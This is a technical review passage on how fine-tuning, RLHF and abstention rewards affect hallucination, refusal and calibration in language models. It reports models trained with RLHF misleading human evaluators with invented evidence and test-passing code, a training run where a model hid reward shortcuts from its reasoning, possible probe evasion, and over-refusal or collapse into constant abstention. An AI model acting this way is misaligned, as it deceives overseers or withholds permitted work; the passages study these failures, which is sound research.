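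After three passes through a full set of long human-written answers, Llama 3.1 8B wrote biographies in which 50.2% of the claims were true. Training on the trimmed answers instead raised this to 70.5%. For the larger Qwen2.5 14B, the gain was only about 5 points. A judge model told to ignore accuracy usually rated Llama's biographies as less informative after training on the trimmed answers, so some of the gain probably came from leaving information out.

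### Forgetting caused by similar facts

Another possible explanation for the harm to known facts is that the new facts damage the old ones. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, treat these hallucinations as forgetting and count only wrong answers to questions the model had answered correctly before fine-tuning. They trained Qwen 2.5 1.5B on 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown facts, and set aside other HighlyKnown facts for testing.

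In the first pass or two, the model learned to answer questions in the required format, and accuracy on the held-out facts reached 93%. Accuracy then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the Unknown facts. It stayed high when the training set contained no Unknown facts, so fine-tuning alone did not cause the drop.

Kaplan and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to freeze part of the network and train only the attention layers, which move information between positions in the text. The model learned the format but almost no new facts. The second was self-distillation. They trained the model on known facts for one pass, saved a copy, and continued training on everything with a penalty, similar to the one in RLHF, for moving the model's output probabilities away from the copy's.

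| Training | New facts learned | Held-out facts still right |
|---|---|---|
| All weights | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Feed-forward layers only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| All weights, with self-distillation | over 93% | 91% |
| All weights, no Unknown facts | – | 95.8% |

With self-distillation, the model learned nearly as many new facts as before, and accuracy on held-out facts dropped by about 2 points instead of 15. Penalising changes to the weights worked much less well, leaving held-out accuracy between 78% and 84%.

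The remedies also helped with Alpaca, a collection of general instructions and responses. Before fine-tuning, the model got 82.0% of the held-out facts right. Standard fine-tuning reduced this to 79.5%, whereas self-distillation raised it to 85.2% and attention-only training to 86.0%. A judge model rated the self-distilled model's responses slightly higher than those from standard fine-tuning, and the attention-only model's somewhat lower.

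To find out why models forget, Kaplan and colleagues made up places and assigned them to real countries. Some names combined parts of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others were random codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned both kinds perfectly. After it learned a million facts about places with realistic names, its accuracy on real places fell by 39 points. With random codes, it fell by no more than 4 points at any scale. Names that mixed real fragments with pieces of code fell in between.

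Their explanation treats the model as a memory in which each subject has a vector *k*, a list of numbers that represents it. When the model learns a new fact, the score of a candidate answer for an old subject changes by about

η × *A* × (*k*_new · *k*_old)

Here η is the size of the training step, *A* depends on the answers, and the product in brackets measures how much the two subjects' vectors overlap. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece therefore also raises the score of "Greece" for Milan. The model forgets where Milan is once "Greece" scores higher than "Italy", so the facts it forgets most easily are those whose correct answer scored only slightly above the alternatives. The account predicts which conditions cause more forgetting, but not the exact amounts.

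*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes a related finding, that newly learned answers become more probable even in unrelated contexts. Kaplan and colleagues also point out that the damage may affect recall and leave the stored fact intact, so a drop in accuracy on known facts does not show that the model has lost them for good.

The result with the codes counts against Schulman's account as an explanation for lost knowledge. The facts were equally unfamiliar to the model with both sets of names, but only one set did much damage. However, Schulman was mainly concerned with questions the model never knew how to answer, which this experiment did not test.

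### Unfamiliar questions and blind guesses

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2025), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, tested those questions directly. They reasoned that a model can't easily learn the separate answers to unfamiliar training questions, but it can reduce its average loss by making the same blind guess for all of them. In supervised fine-tuning, the best blind guess gives each answer a probability equal to its share of the unfamiliar examples. If the model keeps guessing this way, its errors on new unfamiliar questions should have the same proportions.

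They checked this with Llama 2 7B and multiple-choice questions. In one training set, the right answers to unfamiliar questions were evenly spread over A, B, C and D. In another, half were B and half were C. As test questions became less familiar, the probabilities from the model trained on the first set approached an even spread over the four options, and those from the model trained on the second approached half B and half C. On familiar questions, both models favoured the right answer.

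Kang and colleagues worked with TriviaQA, a set of short factual questions, and replaced the answers to unfamiliar training questions with "I don't know". The model then gave that reply more often as test questions became less familiar. When they instead put the same number of "I don't know" labels on randomly chosen questions, the model abstained about equally often on familiar and unfamiliar ones. Rewards that favoured abstaining over a wrong answer had a similar effect to relabelling the unfamiliar questions.

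Gekhman and colleagues tried the same relabelling on their even mix of known and Unknown facts. The model then answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. Across all questions, errors fell from 57% to 22%, and correct answers fell from 43% to 36%. Extended training no longer reduced accuracy on the questions the model answered.

A long answer usually contains both familiar and unfamiliar claims, so labeling the whole answer "I don't know" doesn't work. Kang and colleagues instead used reinforcement learning, giving 2 points for each true claim and taking off 3 for each false one. A reward model estimated these scores, because checking every training answer against documents would have been too slow. But reward models, like language models, guess on unfamiliar subjects. If the unfamiliar answers in a reward model's training data mostly have high scores, it will score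 unfamiliar falsehoods highly too, and the language model will learn to write more of them. Underestimates do less harm, since they only discourage some true claims.

A *conservative* reward model gives low scores to unfamiliar claims. To make one, Kang and colleagues had the base model, Llama 2, write answers, scored these against documents, and trained a reward model on the results, starting from the same base model. Claims that were unfamiliar to the model writing the answers were therefore also unfamiliar to the reward model. Most of these claims were false, so the reward model learned to give low scores when it lacked the relevant knowledge. For comparison, they trained a standard reward model on answers by GPT-3.5, which had knowledge that Llama 2 lacked. On biographies and plot summaries, training with the conservative reward model led to far fewer false claims than training with the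 standard one, and about as many true claims.

The benefit may depend on the length of the output. Liu, Chang and colleagues (2025) repeated the method with Llama 3 8B in *Fictitious Synthetic Data Can Improve LLM Factuality via Prerequisite Learning*. They found that 33.2% of the claims in the model's biographies were true, compared with 32.7% after supervised fine-tuning. They attribute the weaker result to the length of their biographies, which contained about 21 claims each, compared with only 2.7 for the original model.

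### Learning a skill without learning the facts

Liu and colleagues' own method, Prereq-Tune, keeps new facts out of the finished model. It uses LoRAs, small sets of extra weights that developers can train, attach and remove while the base model's weights stay fixed. The training has two stages:

1. A *knowledge LoRA* learns every fact that the fine-tuning answers contain, from many paraphrases of each.
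2. The knowledge LoRA stays attached but frozen, and a *skill LoRA* learns the task, such as writing a biography.

Developers then remove the knowledge LoRA and keep the skill LoRA. The model already had all the facts it needed during the second stage, so the training did not encourage it to make any up.

The method works even when every fact is fictional. Liu and colleagues invented people and gave the same person different facts in different knowledge LoRAs. The skill LoRA could reduce its loss only by using the facts in whichever knowledge LoRA was attached. To test this, they made two new knowledge LoRAs, one in which the invented Mira Telka is an astrophysicist and one in which she is an architect. On questions about such people, the answers matched the attached version about 95% of the time. With neither attached, the model did no better than one that had never seen any fictional data.

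On biographies of real people, 45.3% of the resulting model's claims were true, compared with 32.7% after standard supervised fine-tuning. It made 16.0 claims per biography instead of 20.8. Multiplying these averages suggests about 7 true claims in both cases, but about 9 false ones instead of 14, so the model mostly left out errors. Prereq-Tune was also the most accurate method at each length of training biography that Liu and colleagues tested. When they trained a model on the fictional biographies without the knowledge stage, accuracy fell to 15.4%.

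Prereq-Tune's gains on short questions were much smaller. Accuracy on PopQA, a set of factual questions, rose from 46.4% to 47.9%.

### Preference training and the number of correct details

Ouyang and colleagues reported in 2022 that InstructGPT, which was trained with RLHF, made up information in 21% of its responses on tasks where the answer should use only the supplied text, compared with 41% for GPT-3, its base model. Supervised fine-tuning alone produced even fewer inventions than the full RLHF process, although people preferred the RLHF model's answers overall. The improvement over GPT-3 therefore can't be credited to training on human preferences.

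Preferences can also target factual accuracy. In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (2023), Tian, Mitchell and colleagues sampled several answers to each prompt, split them into separate claims, and checked the claims against Wikipedia. They then applied direct preference optimization to pairs of answers, with the more accurate answer as the preferred one. Biographies by the resulting Llama 2 7B model averaged 2.0 wrong facts and 17.1 correct ones, compared with 6.4 and 19.0 for Llama 2 Chat, Meta's own RLHF version. The improvement over Llama 2 Chat was therefore entirely in errors. Compared with the supervised model from which training began, correct facts rose from about 12 to 17.

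Liu and colleagues could not reproduce the gain with Llama 3 8B. The original data was unavailable, so they collected their own. They found that 31.9% of claims were true, slightly below the result of supervised fine-tuning alone.

Later work replaced fixed pairs with reinforcement learning on newly generated answers. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) describe how a model can raise the share of its claims that are true by making fewer claims or changing the subject. When asked who Leon Wildes is, one of their early models replied that he is an immigration attorney, then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

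Their reward for an answer with *T* claims, of which a web search supports *F*, is

*F*/(*T* + 1) + λ log(1 + *F*) + μ*R*

The first term rewards precision, the second rewards detail, and *R* is 1 if a judge model rates the answer above the original model's and 0 otherwise. The weights are λ and μ. The "+ 1" in the first term mildly discourages very short answers, because a single supported claim scores 0.5 on that term, while fifty out of fifty score 0.98.

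Chen and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with several versions of this reward. The table gives averages over six benchmarks. The last column shows how often a judge model preferred the trained model's answers over the original model's.

| Reward | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Precision | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 23.5 | 22.1 | 45.0% | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 30.0 | 10.1 | 69.7% | 43.5% |
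| Precision and detail | 38.3 | 10.5 | 74.5% | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 29.0 | 10.8 | 68.1% | 54.4% |
| All three, with more weight on detail | 44.2 | 17.0 | 67.0% | 45.7% |

The version with precision and detail has the best precision but the worst answers, because the model added true but general statements. The version with precision and relevance has the best overall result, with about half as many unsupported claims, more supported ones, and answers that the judge slightly preferred. Direct preference optimization achieved nearly the same precision, 67.8%, but the judge preferred its answers only 37.8% of the time. All these measurements are automatic, with no human checks, and a claim that the search didn't support may still be true.

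The same benchmarks show that ordinary reinforcement learning on mathematics and code does not make models more factual. DeepSeek-R1 could count the letters that DeepSeek-V3 miscounted, but its precision on long answers was 44.7%, compared with 55.0% for V3, and it gave fewer supported details.

*Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) reports that models make more false statements in their intermediate reasoning when training rewards only the final result, and proposes factual feedback on each step. Such feedback may not help with long answers. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) suggests that errors accumulate over a long chain of reasoning, but finds that supervising the chain did not significantly improve long answers.

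Another approach is to reward coverage explicitly. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines a reward for truthful claims with a checklist of facts that a good answer should include. A model that avoids errors by giving short answers therefore earns less reward if it omits those facts. The checklist and the truthfulness scorer are ready before training, so the method needs no live search.

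### When feedback rewards the appearance of truth

RLHF can weaken the link between a model's confidence and its accuracy. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) compares the model's answers to multiple-choice exam questions before and after post-training. The average gap between the probability the model gave its answers and the share that were right rose from 0.7 to 7.4 percentage points. RLHF favours answers that score well, but it does not require the model's probabilities to match how often those answers are true.

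Much of a model's information about its uncertainty seems to survive RLHF. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues found similar miscalibration in an RLHF model from Anthropic, and largely corrected it by adjusting the temperature, a setting that flattens or sharpens all of a model's probabilities in the same way. Adjusting the temperature adds no information, so the model's probabilities must still have reflected its uncertainty. In *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023), Tian and colleagues found that when RLHF models stated their confidence in words as a percentage, it was often better calibrated than their probabilities.

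Misled evaluators are a more serious problem because their judgments are also the training signal. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues gave people a few minutes to judge either computer programs or answers to questions about long passages. After RLHF, the models were no better at the tasks, but people approved their work more often. The share of incorrect work that people accepted as correct rose by 24 percentage points for the questions and 18 for the programs. Some answers used invented or selectively chosen evidence, and some programs passed the simple tests that evaluators wrote but failed more thorough ones.

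An error count can fall even when the model makes as many errors as before, if evaluators notice fewer of them. Suppose a model gives 500 wrong answers. If evaluators accept 40% of them as correct, they record 300 errors. If they accept 64%, they record 180. Comparing answers with a fixed key, as SimpleQA does, avoids this problem. For long answers, Kang and colleagues' conservative reward model and Chen and colleagues' web searches make it harder for an unfounded claim to earn a high score, but neither study tested whether people would still be misled.

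Google has reported a similar effect with shortcuts, which are ways of earning a reward without doing the task properly. Shortcuts are not hallucinations, so this is only an analogy. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (Google, 2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), analyses a small training run that put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. The run was not part of any production model.

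During training, terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. Judged only by how often it mentioned shortcuts, the model would have seemed to be behaving better.

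### Telling new knowledge from better expression

Researchers need to know what a model could produce before fine-tuning to tell whether fine-tuning added knowledge. Gekhman and colleagues, and Kaplan and colleagues, sorted the facts in advance and tested new and old ones separately, so their designs can show a model learning new facts, recalling old ones better, or losing access to them. The designs are weakest for the Unknown group, the facts that the model failed to produce in 170 attempts. Calderon and colleagues' work suggests that the model may still have stored some of these facts, so a few that appear new may be old ones that training made accessible.

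Prereq-Tune with fictional data more cleanly separates learning new facts from using stored knowledge. The model's improvement on biographies of real people can't come from facts it learned in training, because those were all about people who don't exist. But the improvement is relative to standard fine-tuning, which may have damaged the model's recall. The result shows that a model trained with Prereq-Tune uses its stored knowledge better than one trained with standard fine-tuning, but not that it improves on the base model.

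The reinforcement-learning experiments on long answers did not first sort facts by whether the original model could already answer questions about them. In Chen and colleagues' method, the model never reads the search results, which affect only the score. One score per answer can't teach a model many facts about people and subjects it did not train on, so the rise from 23.5 to 29.0 supported claims probably comes from better recall or a safer choice of claims. Sorting the claims by what the original model knew, as Gekhman and colleagues did with short questions, would help distinguish the two.

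## Experiments that reward a model for saying "I don't know"

To teach a model to say "I don't know", developers must first choose the questions on which it should say so. In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) chose them by testing the model. They asked a base model each training question once. They then added "I am sure" to the correct answer in the training data if the model's reply had matched it, and "I am unsure" if it hadn't. After fine-tuning, the model answered each new question and then stated whether it was sure. Gekhman and colleagues and Kang and colleagues later used the same idea when they replaced the answers to unfamiliar questions with "I don't know".

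Zhang and colleagues measured accuracy only on the questions the model answered. That figure means little by itself, since a model could reach 100% by answering one easy question. They also ranked all the answers by confidence and scored how well this ranking placed correct answers above wrong ones. On unfamiliar topics in ParaRel, a set of factual questions, LLaMA 13B scored 77.3 with their method and 64.1 with ordinary fine-tuning. LLaMA 7B scored lower with their method, at 74.6 compared with 78.1.

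These labels describe the model as it was before fine-tuning, and they can teach it to refuse far too often. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B in a similar way on general factual questions. The fine-tuned model abstained on 91.3% of the grade-school mathematics problems in the GSM8K benchmark, although the original model solved 83%. Their own method uses reinforcement learning, so the training signal depends on the model's current answers.

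### How a third reward changes the update

TruthRL gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. The training algorithm is group-relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each question, the model writes a group of answers, and the algorithm converts each reward *r* into an advantage:

advantage = (*r* − the group's mean reward) / the group's standard deviation

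The update makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose a group of eight responses contains 2 correct answers, 3 abstentions and 3 wrong answers. With TruthRL's rewards, the mean is −1/8 and the standard deviation is about 0.78. The table compares the advantages with those from the usual right-or-wrong reward, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else.

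| Answer | Number | Three-outcome reward | Advantage | Right-or-wrong reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2 | 1 | 1.44 | 1 | 1.73 |
| Abstention | 3 | 0 | 0.16 | 0 | −0.58 |
| Wrong | 3 | −1 | −1.12 | 0 | −0.58 |

The update discourages an honest abstention exactly as much as a false answer under the right-or-wrong reward, but slightly encourages abstention on this question under the three-outcome reward.

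It does so because the model's attempts are wrong too often. If an attempt has probability *p* of being right, its expected reward is *p* − (1 − *p*), or 2*p* − 1. This exceeds the reward for abstaining, which is zero, only when *p* is above 0.5. Here 2 of the 5 attempts were right, so *p* is about 0.4 and an average attempt earns −0.2. If one of the wrong answers had been right, *p* would be 0.6 and the advantage of abstaining would be −0.16. This is the scoring rule from the theory of grading with a confidence threshold, with the threshold set at 0.5.

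### What TruthRL changed

Wei, Yang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on CRAG, a benchmark of factual questions, and tested them on CRAG and three other question sets. They ran every test with and without retrieved documents. The table shows the results for Llama on CRAG, with abstentions calculated as the remainder.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right, with documents | Wrong, with documents | Abstained, with documents |
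|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.1% | 44.5% | 15.4% | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 28.9% | 71.1% | 0% | 50.7% | 49.3% | 0% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 42.8% | 57.2% | 0% | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| TruthRL | 38.7% | 16.3% | 45.0% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

Without documents, TruthRL cut errors by 28 points and correct answers by 1.4 points. Nearly all the additional abstentions therefore replaced errors, and there is no sign that the model learned new facts. With documents, TruthRL also raised correct answers by about 8 points, so the model became better at using what it read. Without documents, Qwen's errors fell from 48.1% to 8.7%, but its correct answers fell more than the first model's, from 30.6% to 24.9%.

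On a subset of hard questions that almost none of the methods could answer, the TruthRL model abstained 84.5% of the time, while the models trained by supervised fine-tuning or the right-or-wrong reward answered nearly all of them wrong. But a model that always abstained would have done even better on this subset.

### Reasoning training and lost refusals

Developers commonly use right-or-wrong rewards to train models to reason, and this training has the same side effect. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four models on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems, then tested them on problems that have no answer. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30% of the unanswerable word problems in one test set before this training and 8% after it. One problem is about consecutive whole numbers on a blackboard but no longer gives the first number.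 A model with this training assumed that there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

To restore refusals, Shi and colleagues used OpenAI's o3-mini to edit problems so that they were unanswerable, for instance by deleting a necessary condition. They replaced 10% of the training problems with these and rewarded Qwen for refusing them. After this training, Qwen refused 85% of the unanswerable word problems. Its accuracy on GSM8K was 85%, compared with 90% after training without the edited problems.

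Refusals also rose from 9% to 99% on unanswerable factual questions, such as where all aliens are located. Shi and colleagues conclude that the models learned to recognise the limits of their knowledge, but their test can't establish this because all its answerable questions were mathematical. A model that refused every factual question would have scored 100% on the factual questions.

Later methods make blanket refusal less rewarding. *Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) deducts a point when the model refuses a solvable problem. On an unsolvable one, a refusal earns 0.3, and correctly identifying what is missing earns another 0.7. For example, if a problem gives an equation for *x* and asks for *x*² + *y*, the model must point out that *y* is undefined to earn the 0.7. The trained model has three billion parameters and handles unanswerable questions about as well as the much larger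 DeepSeek-R1.

Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, compared reasoning models from six families with versions that had only instruction training. The reasoning models had a much larger gap between how well they answered and how well they abstained. They identified the missing information within about the first quarter of their written reasoning, but then kept going, often to a made-up answer. Human participants, by contrast, spent about as long on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones.

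Tsvilodub and colleagues added a reward that discourages a model from reasoning further once it has established whether the question is missing information. Abstention performance improved by 14.7% on average, and the reasoning became 44% shorter. The models had already written down the reason to abstain, so the training mainly improved their use of it. It is also easier to check whether a model has noticed a gap in the question than a gap in its own knowledge, because the evidence is in the prompt.

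### Adjusting the reward for abstaining

Developers can make a model more or less cautious by changing the reward for abstaining from 0 to some other value *a*. Answering then pays when 2*p* − 1 is above *a*, or equivalently when *p* is above (1 + *a*)/2. Wei, Yang and colleagues tried three values with Llama on CRAG, with documents:

| Reward for abstaining | Answering pays above | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
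|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Raising the reward from −0.5 to 0 cut errors by 7.5 points and right answers by only 1.1 points. Raising it to 0.5 cut errors by another 3.6 points but right answers by another 6.1. Most of the answers lost in the second step were therefore right. This is expected from the thresholds, because the model should now also withhold answers with a 50–75% chance of being right.

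Small models can react much more sharply. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) used multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams, with "I don't know" as an extra option. With rewards for abstaining of −0.5, −0.25, 0 and 0.3, IBM's Granite-3.3-2B abstained on 0%, 7%, 78% and 100% of questions, and Qwen-3-4B on 0%, 6.5%, 16% and 41%. At a reward of 0.3, Qwen's errors fell from 27.3% before training to 10.3%, but its right answers also fell from 65.4% to 48.0%, so it lost about one right answer for every error it avoided.

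Rewards alone did not increase abstention on open-ended mathematics. Granite abstained on only 0.03% of these problems before training, so the algorithm almost never had an abstention to reinforce. Jha and colleagues therefore first fine-tuned models on data in which a random 30% of the answers were "I don't know". They also tried this on the medical questions, which allows a comparison with selective abstention.

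### Selective abstention and indiscriminate abstention

A fall in errors is evidence of self-knowledge only if the model abstains mainly on questions it would otherwise get wrong. One can test this by comparing the share of questions it attempts with its accuracy on those attempts, as with GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA. That accuracy rises if the model abstains selectively but stays the same if it abstains at random. The figures below are calculated from the two papers' results, and those for Llama come from tests without documents.

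| Model and training | Questions attempted | Right, of those attempted |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG, before training | 85% | 47% |
| Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG, TruthRL | 55% | 70% |
| Qwen-3-4B on medical questions, before training | 93% | 71% |
| Qwen-3-4B, rewards only | 58% | 82% |
| Qwen-3-4B, random refusals first, then rewards | 79% | 65% |
| Granite-3.3-2B on medical questions, before training | 93% | 48% |
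| Granite-3.3-2B, random refusals first, then rewards | 79% | 49% |

TruthRL and the rewards-only version of Qwen pass this test. The two models that first learned random refusals fail it, because they abstained on about 14 percentage points more of the questions but the answers they did attempt were no more reliable, or were less reliable. Jha and colleagues tested on only about 100 questions, so small differences mean little, but these results don't suggest that the extra abstentions were on the right questions.

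Accuracy on attempted questions can rise because a model answers better or because it chooses better which questions to attempt. When Llama answered without documents, its total number of right answers fell slightly, so better selection explains the higher accuracy. The selection may be fairly crude, such as abstaining on types of question the model usually gets wrong. That is still usable information about its own reliability, though less precise than detecting whether it has stored a particular fact.

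Llama already had some of this information before TruthRL training. When Wei, Yang and colleagues sampled several responses to each question from the original model and took the most common one, errors fell while accuracy and abstentions rose. TruthRL seems to have taught the model to use that information in a single response.

### Using the group to judge difficulty

A fixed reward for abstaining is the same on every question, however likely the model was to answer correctly. *KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) instead bases the reward on the model's other answers to the same question. If at least one answer in the group is right, right answers get 1, and errors and abstentions both get −1. If none is right, abstentions get 1 and errors get −1. The earlier group of eight contained two right answers, so KARL would give its abstentions an advantage of −0.58, the same as its errors. The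 aim is to train the model to recall facts that it can sometimes produce.

Training has two stages. In the first, half of the questions use the right-or-wrong reward, so that groups with no right answer have no effect on the update. The second uses KARL's reward throughout. When Gao and colleagues used only the right-or-wrong reward in the first stage, the model stopped abstaining and never started again. These are their results for Llama 3.1 8B on NaturalQuestions, a set of real search queries:

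| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right, of those attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7% | 55.3% | 6.0% | 41% |
| R-Tuning | 24.8% | 18.4% | 56.8% | 57% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 56.3% | 43.7% | 0% | 56% |
| Three-outcome reward | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% | 75% |
| KARL | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% | 72% |

Compared with the three-outcome reward, KARL raises the share of right answers by 7.8 points and the share of errors by 5.2 points. This trade-off is reasonable for many uses. A lucky guess also makes a question count as answerable, which encourages the model to keep guessing.

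The right-or-wrong reward produced the most correct answers by a wide margin. It also raised accuracy on biomedical questions from 55.8% to 66.0%, although the training questions were general. The model probably became better at recalling or guessing answers to questions it had not trained on. Rewards for abstention can therefore reduce errors while leaving some of the model's knowledge unused.

Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, make a smaller adjustment. They estimate *p* from the attempts in each group and add 1 − 2*p* to the advantage of abstaining. In the group of eight, *p* is 0.4, so this advantage rises from 0.16 to 0.36. Adding the same amount to the reward would be simpler, but it would raise the group's mean and reduce the advantage of a correct answer from 1.44 to 1.32. This weakens the signal from the rare correct answers to hard questions. When Pan and colleagues tried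 changing the reward this way, accuracy fell by 0.76 points.

TIAR's measured benefit is small. AbstentionBench is a collection of answerable and unanswerable questions, divided into 31 parts. TIAR beat the three-outcome reward on 17 of them, on a score that combines identifying the unanswerable questions with not refusing the others. Each result comes from one training run, so more runs would be needed to tell whether TIAR is reliably better. Adding only 0.3 times the correction made both the combined score and accuracy collapse, although training worked with the full correction and with none.

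### Why training can end in constant abstention

Granite's 100% abstention is an example of collapse. It is less surprising with a reward of 0.3 for abstaining, because always abstaining then earns more than answering unless the model is right at least 65% of the time. But Gao and colleagues also saw Llama collapse with the standard reward of 0, in a run with 64 questions per batch.

Their explanation starts with groups that contain only wrong answers and abstentions, which were common early in training. If seven of the eight responses are wrong answers and one is an abstention, the abstention gets an advantage of 2.65 and each wrong answer gets −0.38. Abstaining is right for that question, but the same weights handle every question, so the model also becomes more likely to abstain where it could have answered. Once all eight responses are abstentions, their rewards are equal, so every advantage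 is zero and the model gets no signal to start answering again.

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor*, analyse why the penalty for drifting from the original model doesn't prevent this. Let *P* be the probability that the model attempts an answer, *v* the internal score that determines *P*, and λ the cost of an error. The expected reward is *P* × (*p* − λ(1 − *p*)). A small increase in *v* changes it at the rate

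*P*(1 − *P*) × (*p* − λ(1 − *p*))

The drift penalty pulls *v* back towards its original value *v*₀ with a force of

β × *P*(1 − *P*) × (*v* − *v*₀)

where β is the penalty's strength. Both expressions contain *P*(1 − *P*). This factor is 0.25 when the model attempts half the questions, but only about 0.001 when *P* is 0.001. The reward for answering easy questions and the pull towards the original behaviour therefore fade together.

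In their analysis, collapse requires that answering everything loses points on average, that questions share the parameters that control abstention, and that the model can choose to abstain during training. If every question had its own *v*, the easy ones would keep a high *P*. As the model stops answering, its average reward rises from a negative number towards zero, so the training curve looks like progress.

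Che and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-1.5B, using 500 questions it could answer reliably. Within ten updates, the median probability of attempting an answer fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008. When they forced the model to answer, it was still right 94–97% of the time. In a control run, they removed the reward signal from the hard training questions, and the median stayed at 1.000. A larger model, with seven billion parameters, also stopped answering within ten updates and began again only after more than 6,000.

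The condition about average losses fits the other experiments fairly well. Before training, Granite got slightly more medical questions wrong than right, and Llama got many more of the NaturalQuestions wrong than right. Both collapsed or came close under the standard reward, while Qwen-3-4B, which was right far more often than wrong, did not. Llama on CRAG with documents also started with more right answers than wrong, which may be why TruthRL kept a balance there. The proofs do not fully cover ordinary language models. The experiments also made the model choose between answering and refusing with its first token, so the results may differ for free-form refusals.

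GRPO can also cancel the effect of the penalty size that developers choose. In a group with seven abstentions and one wrong answer, the wrong answer's advantage is −2.65 whether the penalty is 1 point or 9, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. A 9-point penalty should make the model answer only when it is more than 90% confident. But when attempts are rare, the update encourages it to answer whenever it is more than 50% confident.

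*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) tries to prevent collapse in models that search before they answer. It bases the reward for abstaining on the question's estimated difficulty and adjusts that reward with a penalty calculated over the whole batch. Che and colleagues recommend a larger change, in which the model answers every question during training and reports its confidence. Developers can then withhold low-confidence answers when they deploy the model.

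### Training a model to state its confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had already trained a model to report confidence in this way. It writes an answer and a confidence *c* between 0 and 1. With *y* equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

*y* − (*c* − *y*)²

The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure for forecasts. If the answer has a 40% chance of being right, reporting 0.4 gives an expected reward of 0.16, and reporting 0.9 gives −0.09. In general, the expected reward is highest when *c* = *p*, where it equals *p*². This increases with *p*, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

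A logarithmic penalty lacks this property, because the model could earn more by being wrong on purpose. The same answer, with its 40% chance of being correct, would have an expected reward of about −0.27 even if the model reported its confidence honestly. An answer that is certainly wrong, given with a confidence of 0, would earn 0.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that combine several facts, and removed some of the passages needed to answer them. After ordinary right-or-wrong training, the model was 63.0% accurate, with an average gap of 0.37 between its confidence and its accuracy. With their reward, it was 62.1% accurate and the gap was 0.03. On six other question sets, the gap was 0.21 with their reward, compared with 0.46 after ordinary training and 0.40 for the base model.

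When one right and one wrong answer were picked at random, the model had higher confidence in the right one 69% of the time with the new reward, compared with 50%, or chance, after ordinary training. This suggests that the new reward helped the model tell its good answers from its bad ones. A small gap alone wouldn't show that, since the model could also close the gap by always reporting its average accuracy.

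However, the probabilities that the ordinarily trained model gave to the words of its answers still ranked the right answer higher 72% of the time. Damani and colleagues' reward therefore seems to have taught the model to report information it already had on these questions. On the other six question sets, the new model's stated confidence did better, at 68% compared with 60% for the probabilities, so the training may also have produced a signal that works more widely.

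Che and colleagues tested a similar reward with twice the weight on correctness. They argue that the weight should exceed 1 because *p*² is flat at zero, which gives the model almost no incentive to improve on questions it nearly always gets wrong. Their 1.5-billion-parameter model became more accurate and better calibrated instead of collapsing, and the share of questions it was confident enough to answer rose from 47% to about 80%. They used a small classifier to read confidence from the model's internal state, so the result does not establish that confidence stated in words would work as well.

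### Rewards from internal signals

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used a model's internal states to compute its training reward. They had Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT write long answers and used Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search to check the claims. They trained probes to predict the results of these checks from Gemma's internal states. When a probe flags a claim, the system prompts the model to keep, retract or correct it. Other probes score the retraction or correction, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring ones more likely.

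A model trained against a probe might learn to change its internal states so that the probe no longer works. To make this harder, Prasad and colleagues calculated the rewards from a copy of the original Gemma that the training could not alter. They found no sign that the model evaded the probes, but accept that it might with longer training.

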